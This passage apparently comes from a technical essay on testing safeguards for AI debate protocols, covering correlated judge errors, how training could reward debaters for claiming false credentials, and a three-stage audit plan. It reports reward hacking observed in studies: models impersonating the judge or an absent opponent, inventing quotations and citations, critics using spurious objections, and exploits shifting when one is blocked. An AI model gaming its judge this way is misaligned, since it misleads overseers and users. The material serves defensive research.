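Voting removes scattered mistakes, because the other judges outvote them, but it strengthens a bias that most of the judges share. An auditor who looked only at average accuracy would conclude that seven judges were better than one, even though a debater that claimed expertise whenever it was losing would fool the panel more easily than a single judge.

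Real judge models share many errors. *SLMJury* (2026) tested how well small models judge whether answers are correct. The best three-judge jury scored 89.61%, and the best single judge scored 89.55%. If three judges were each right 88% of the time and their errors were independent, their majority vote would be right 96% of the time. Choosing models from different developers may not be enough to make their errors independent. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* found that plausible explanations misled models from several developers, although Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers when they saw an explanation.

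A designer should therefore choose judges whose errors overlap least. If two judges are each wrong on 30% of test debates and their errors are independent, they should both be wrong on about 9%. If they are both wrong on 25%, the second judge adds little. Many of the test debates should give the expert title to the wrong side, because those debates would reveal a shared bias toward titles. The judges should also vote before seeing each other's verdicts.

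Weighting votes by confidence is riskier for models than for people. The distilled DeepSeek model described earlier grew more confident when a physician endorsed a wrong answer, so a weighted vote could give the most influence to the judges that had deferred to the expert. Weighting votes by measured accuracy avoids this problem.

The auditor should run the swap test on the panel's verdict as well as on each member's. Suppose a side wins 60% of individual verdicts when it has the title and 40% when its opponent does, a verdict shift of 20 points. If seven such judges vote independently, the side wins 71% of panel verdicts when it has the title and 29% when its opponent does. The panel's verdict shift is 42 points, about twice each member's.

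## Testing the protections while debaters are trained to win

A safeguard can pass every test on finished debates and still fail during training, because training rewards debaters for whatever gets past it. In training experiments, models have learned to bluff, to invent quotations and to impersonate the judge. No published study appears to have observed a model learning to claim professional credentials, but the debate training experiments of 2026 used mathematics, where claiming a title gives a debater little advantage. Designers therefore need to test each safeguard on debaters trained with it in place.

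### How training can reward a title

A debater doesn't have to plan to deceive the judge. The habit can grow in five steps:

1. The debater writes eight speeches on the same question. By chance, one begins "Speaking as a board-certified physician".
2. The judge model gives that speech six votes out of eight, while the others average four.
3. The training algorithm makes speeches that beat the group's average more likely. It can't tell which sentence earned the votes, so it reinforces the title along with the argument.
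4. The next question needs a different argument, but the same title works again. Over thousands of questions, the title earns rewards more consistently than any single argument.
5. The debater claims the title more often, which gives training more chances to reward it.

Kenton and colleagues offer a reason to expect the fourth step. In their experiments, learning to convince a judge carried over to new questions more easily than learning to solve them. They suggest this is because a judge's errors are similar across questions, while mathematical skills are more specific.

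A debater gains by claiming a title whether or not its opponent has one. Suppose a title adds 9 percentage points to a debater's chance of winning. Between evenly matched debaters, it raises that chance from 50% to 59% if the opponent has no title, and from 41% to 50% if the opponent has one. Training therefore pushes both debaters to claim titles. Once both always do, the titles cancel out, and the habit doesn't show up in the win rate or the judge's accuracy. It can still do harm, because the model may go on to tell users that it is a physician.

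Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested which of a judge's weaknesses training exploits first. They trained a small model on mathematics problems with an AI judge as its only source of reward. In most runs, they first taught the model to give occasional worthless answers of 14 kinds, such as a lone bracket or the words "Thought process:". They then calculated each pattern's exposure, the number of rewards it should earn per training step at the start:

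exposure = responses per step × share that use the pattern × share of those the judge accepts

The model learned to exploit at least one pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first pattern to spread had the highest exposure in all 12, but it was the one the judge accepted most readily in only 6. A judge's greatest weakness may therefore matter less than a smaller one that the model encounters more often.

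All 12 runs used problems that the model found hard. The algorithm compares each answer with seven others to the same problem, and a rewarded answer counts for

√(7(1 − *q*) / 8*q*)

where *q* is the share of the eight that earned a reward. If only one did, it counts for about 2.5. If six did, each counts for about 0.5. In a debate, a debater defending a weak answer seldom wins, so a title that wins the debate for it would earn an unusually large reward.

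These results come from one small model with no opponent, and the researchers had planted the patterns. Without planting, only 19 of 174,760 responses matched any of these patterns, and the control runs showed no exploitation within 300 steps. A debater that almost never claims a title before training may not learn to do so in a short run, so the auditor should measure how often it does so beforehand.

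### What happens when a safeguard blocks one cue

Redaction removes the reward for claiming a title, but debaters may still be rewarded for using other cues. The table adapts the exposure calculation to three cues, with illustrative rates. Because a cue rarely decides a debate alone, the calculation uses the extra wins it brings instead of the judge's acceptance rate.

| Cue | Share of speeches that use it | Added chance of winning | Extra wins per 1,000 speeches |
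|---|---|---|---|
| Professional title | 10% | 9 points | 9 |
| Jargon | 20% | 2 points | 4 |
| Invented citation | 5% | 6 points | 3 |

Without a safeguard, training would probably teach debaters to claim titles first. If the protocol deletes titles, jargon earns the most reward, even though an invented citation sways this judge three times as much. If the protocol also rewrites speeches in plain language, invented citations earn the most.

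Lyu and colleagues observed this kind of displacement. In each of four further runs, they blocked one pattern by rule, and training exploited another. Their exposure scores predicted the new pattern in three of the four. In several other runs, a second pattern overtook the first, and the judge always accepted the second more readily. An auditor who stops testing after finding the first exploit could miss a worse one.

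Debaters will probably turn next to inventing citations, because a redactor should leave real citations in place. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, asked open models 900 questions about law, science and medicine. Asking for sources sharply increased invented citations from models that had been through post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant, but had no such general effect on the raw models. A simple scoring model based only on surface features of citations scored the post-trained models' answers higher 86% of the time, mainly because they contained more citations.

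Naboulsi concludes that reward may have led the models to invent citations, but that this is unproven because they may just have been following the instruction to cite. Either way, a judge that gives credit for citations without opening the sources would reward invented ones. The protocol should confirm that each source exists before the judge sees it.

Litigants also adapt to courts. They look for experts who help their side and whose methods a court will accept, which is why checks on general methods exclude so few experts. But a lawyer can only choose among existing experts, while training changes the debater itself. In a single training run by Lyu and colleagues, the model had 76,800 verdicts to learn from.

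The closest counterpart to shopping for an expert is best-of-N selection, in which a model writes several answers and the protocol keeps the one the judge rates highest. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found that a model trained by self-play against an AI judge learned to exploit the judge. The same pattern appeared under best-of-N selection without any training.

### What debate training has produced so far

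*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported that judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points after debaters trained against each other. Training a consultant brought no such gain.

In 2026, two groups trained a proposer and a critic on mathematics problems with a weaker AI judge. Wells and colleagues (2026) found that the proposer's accuracy rose while the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues think the starting model in that study had already nearly mastered the problems, so it had little left to learn.

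Kenton and colleagues used harder problems and compared three sources of reward.

| Source of reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| AI judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| AI judge, with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the AI judge alone and the answer key. The published statistics overstate the certainty of the 2-point gain because they treat repeated answers to the same question as independent. More importantly, accuracy held steady after the peak when there was a critic. Without one, accuracy fell while the model's reward kept rising, a sign of reward hacking (earning reward by exploiting the judge's errors).

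The model trained without a critic came closest to claiming credentials. It used authoritative language and wrote comments in the name of the judge or of an opponent who wasn't taking part. About 90% of its solutions contained such impersonation by the time training was 30% complete. In one transcript, it wrote a comment in which the absent opponent confirmed that its logic was sound, and the judge accepted the wrong answer. A false endorsement from the judge is a credential cue, though it isn't a claim to professional expertise.

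This happened even though the judge had been instructed to ignore persuasive language and to reject solutions that relied on advanced outside results without proving them. Noticing persuasive language may not be enough. In the detective debates, Liu and colleagues found that 8 of the 13 human judges who alluded to a bias still sided with the biased debater, about the same share as among judges who noticed nothing.

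Training with a critic stopped the proposer from impersonating anyone, but the critic learned to use bold type and capitals and to insist that solutions contained a ["catastrophic, irrefutable flaw"]. When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning, the critic routinely invented quotations from the solution. Adding a rebuttal from the proposer made the weakened judge more reliable, although the proposer also started using capitals and making accusations.

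Training also overrode the debaters' instructions. One prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions, and another told it to make the strongest case against every solution. After training, critics behaved alike under both prompts because they earned rewards only when the proposer lost. An instruction not to claim credentials would probably fail in the same way if such claims helped debaters win.

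In their summary of the work, Kenton and colleagues say they would deploy only the proposer's first answer, so they can tolerate a dishonest critic if the proposer still learns to be right. By the same reasoning, false titles are a more serious problem in the proposer, because a habit of claiming them would carry over into the answers users see. A critic's titles matter if they lead the judge to reject correct answers or overlook real flaws.

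### How strong the pressure could be

Experiments on people give some idea of how persuasive AI already is without training against a particular judge. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first, AI systems and people tried to change participants' views on British policy questions in text conversations. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 percentage points further than elite competitive debaters did. The debaters, four of them world champions, had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours.

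The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it gives. When the researchers limited it to the length and speed of human messages, its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and it did no better than coached debaters. Across the groups tested, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could barely tell when their partner was making things up.

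An AI can persuade people with mostly accurate claims. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 95.7% of a persuasive chatbot's claims met the study's accuracy threshold. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than people even though it used fewer emphatic words, so confident wording didn't explain its advantage. Neither study tested professional titles, and in both the AI spoke unopposed, as in a consultancy.

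Word limits helped in both the persuasion experiments and the debate training by Kenton and colleagues, but they would do little to stop debaters from claiming professional titles. "Speaking as a board-certified physician" takes up only five words of a 100-word speech. A tight limit could make titles more attractive to debaters, because they would have less room to explain their evidence.

### A test plan in three stages

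Training runs are expensive, so the auditor should begin with cheaper tests and train debaters only against the safeguards that pass them.

The first stage uses finished debates with known answers. It extends the swap test by placing the cue on the correct side, the wrong side, both sides or neither. The auditor repeats this for each of five safeguards and for an unprotected judge as a comparison, separating questions the judge usually gets right on its own from those it doesn't. This gives 4 × 6 × 2 = 48 conditions.

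All four placements are needed because they distinguish different failures. The table shows illustrative accuracy for three judges, each right 70% of the time without a cue.

| Judge's reaction to a title | Right side | Wrong side | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defers to it | 79% | 61% | 70% | 70% |
| Distrusts it | 61% | 79% | 70% | 70% |
| Loses track of the argument | 65% | 65% | 60% | 70% |

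The third judge has no verdict shift, so an ordinary swap test would miss its problem.

In the second stage, a debater writes 16 speeches for each question, and the auditor keeps the one the judge rates highest. If 1% of speeches claim a title, about 15% of these sets will contain at least one that does. A judge that always chose such speeches would raise their rate from 1% to about 15% among the kept speeches. The auditor should also check whether the kept speeches contain more jargon or invented citations than the rest. This stage can only reveal behavior that the debater already shows occasionally.

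The third stage trains debaters against each surviving safeguard, and against an unprotected judge for comparison. One run per safeguard isn't enough. Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation in 12 of 21 runs with planted patterns on hard problems. If a weak safeguard failed at that rate, a single run would show no exploitation 43% of the time, and three independent runs would all show none 8% of the time.

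#### How many debates to use

Suppose the auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting an 8-point difference between two conditions in which a side wins about half the time. With the usual 5% significance threshold, each condition needs

*n* = 2 × 0.25 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.08² ≈ 613 debates

The 0.25 is the variance of a verdict that is equally likely to go either way, and the 2 accounts for uncertainty in both conditions. The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detecting an effect.

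The auditor can use the same debates in every condition of the first stage. With 613 easy and 613 hard debates, the 24 combinations of cue placement and safeguard require 29,424 verdicts. Reusing debates makes the comparison more precise. If moving the cue changes 20% of verdicts, 0.2 replaces 2 × 0.25 in the formula, so about 245 debates are enough.

Showing that a safeguard *reduces* the verdict shift by 8 points takes more data, because the auditor has to compare two shifts, each with its own uncertainty. With separate debates in each condition, the requirement doubles to about 1,225. All these figures assume independent debates on varied questions.

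#### What counts as a pass

A safeguard should pass only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the shift lies between −8 and +8 points. A statistically non-significant shift isn't enough, because the test may have been too small to detect a real one. With 613 separate debates per condition, the margin of error is 5.6 points, and even a perfect safeguard would pass only about 60% of the time. If the judge instead sees the same 613 debates twice, with the cue on the opposite side the second time, and 20% of verdicts change, the margin falls to 3.5 points and a perfect safeguard would pass about 99% of the time.

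The 8-point limit is a compromise between strictness and cost. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) shows that a few wrong verdicts can cause a large error in what a model learns, so a designer with a larger budget should set a tighter limit.

A safeguard should also meet that limit on hard questions alone, since an average over all questions could hide a large shift on the hard ones. It also must not make the judge much less accurate, because otherwise a judge that ignored both debaters could pass. A reasonable rule is to use the whole confidence interval again and reject any safeguard if the interval includes a drop in accuracy of more than 5 points in debates without a cue.

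The test should include cues that weren't used to build the safeguard. If the designer tuned a redactor on mentions of physicians and professors, the auditor could test it on hospital pharmacists, government advisers and invented clinical guidelines. A safeguard that fails on these has probably learned only to recognize particular words.

#### Retesting during training

The auditor should repeat the tests after every tenth of the training run, using saved copies of the debaters (checkpoints). The impersonation that Kenton and colleagues saw had nearly peaked before training was a third complete. Each checkpoint has to write new debates, because the original debates can't show how the debaters have adapted.

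Some of these debates should match a current debater against an earlier version of itself. Kenton and colleagues did this because both debaters can change while their win rate stays level. If the current version wins more often but isn't right more often, the auditor should look for a new trick.

At each checkpoint, the auditor should also count how often debaters claim expertise in the text before redaction. The auditor should count titles, claims of personal experience and citations to nonexistent sources separately, and record whether the speaker was defending the right answer. If redaction works, a title doesn't help a debater win, so the count should stay roughly level. A rising count suggests that some trace of the title still reaches the judge. If the auditor finds no claims in 1,000 speeches, the true rate is probably below 0.3%, but it could still grow.

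The program that counts these claims should not affect rewards, or training may teach debaters to claim expertise in ways the program can't detect. Lyu and colleagues used their detectors only for monitoring. They also counted a pattern as exploited only after it had risen by at least 5 points at two evaluations in a row, which reduces false alarms.

If a safeguard fails, the designer should return to the last checkpoint that passed, change the safeguard and rerun the whole test. Blocking only the offending phrase risks the displacement that Lyu and colleagues saw.
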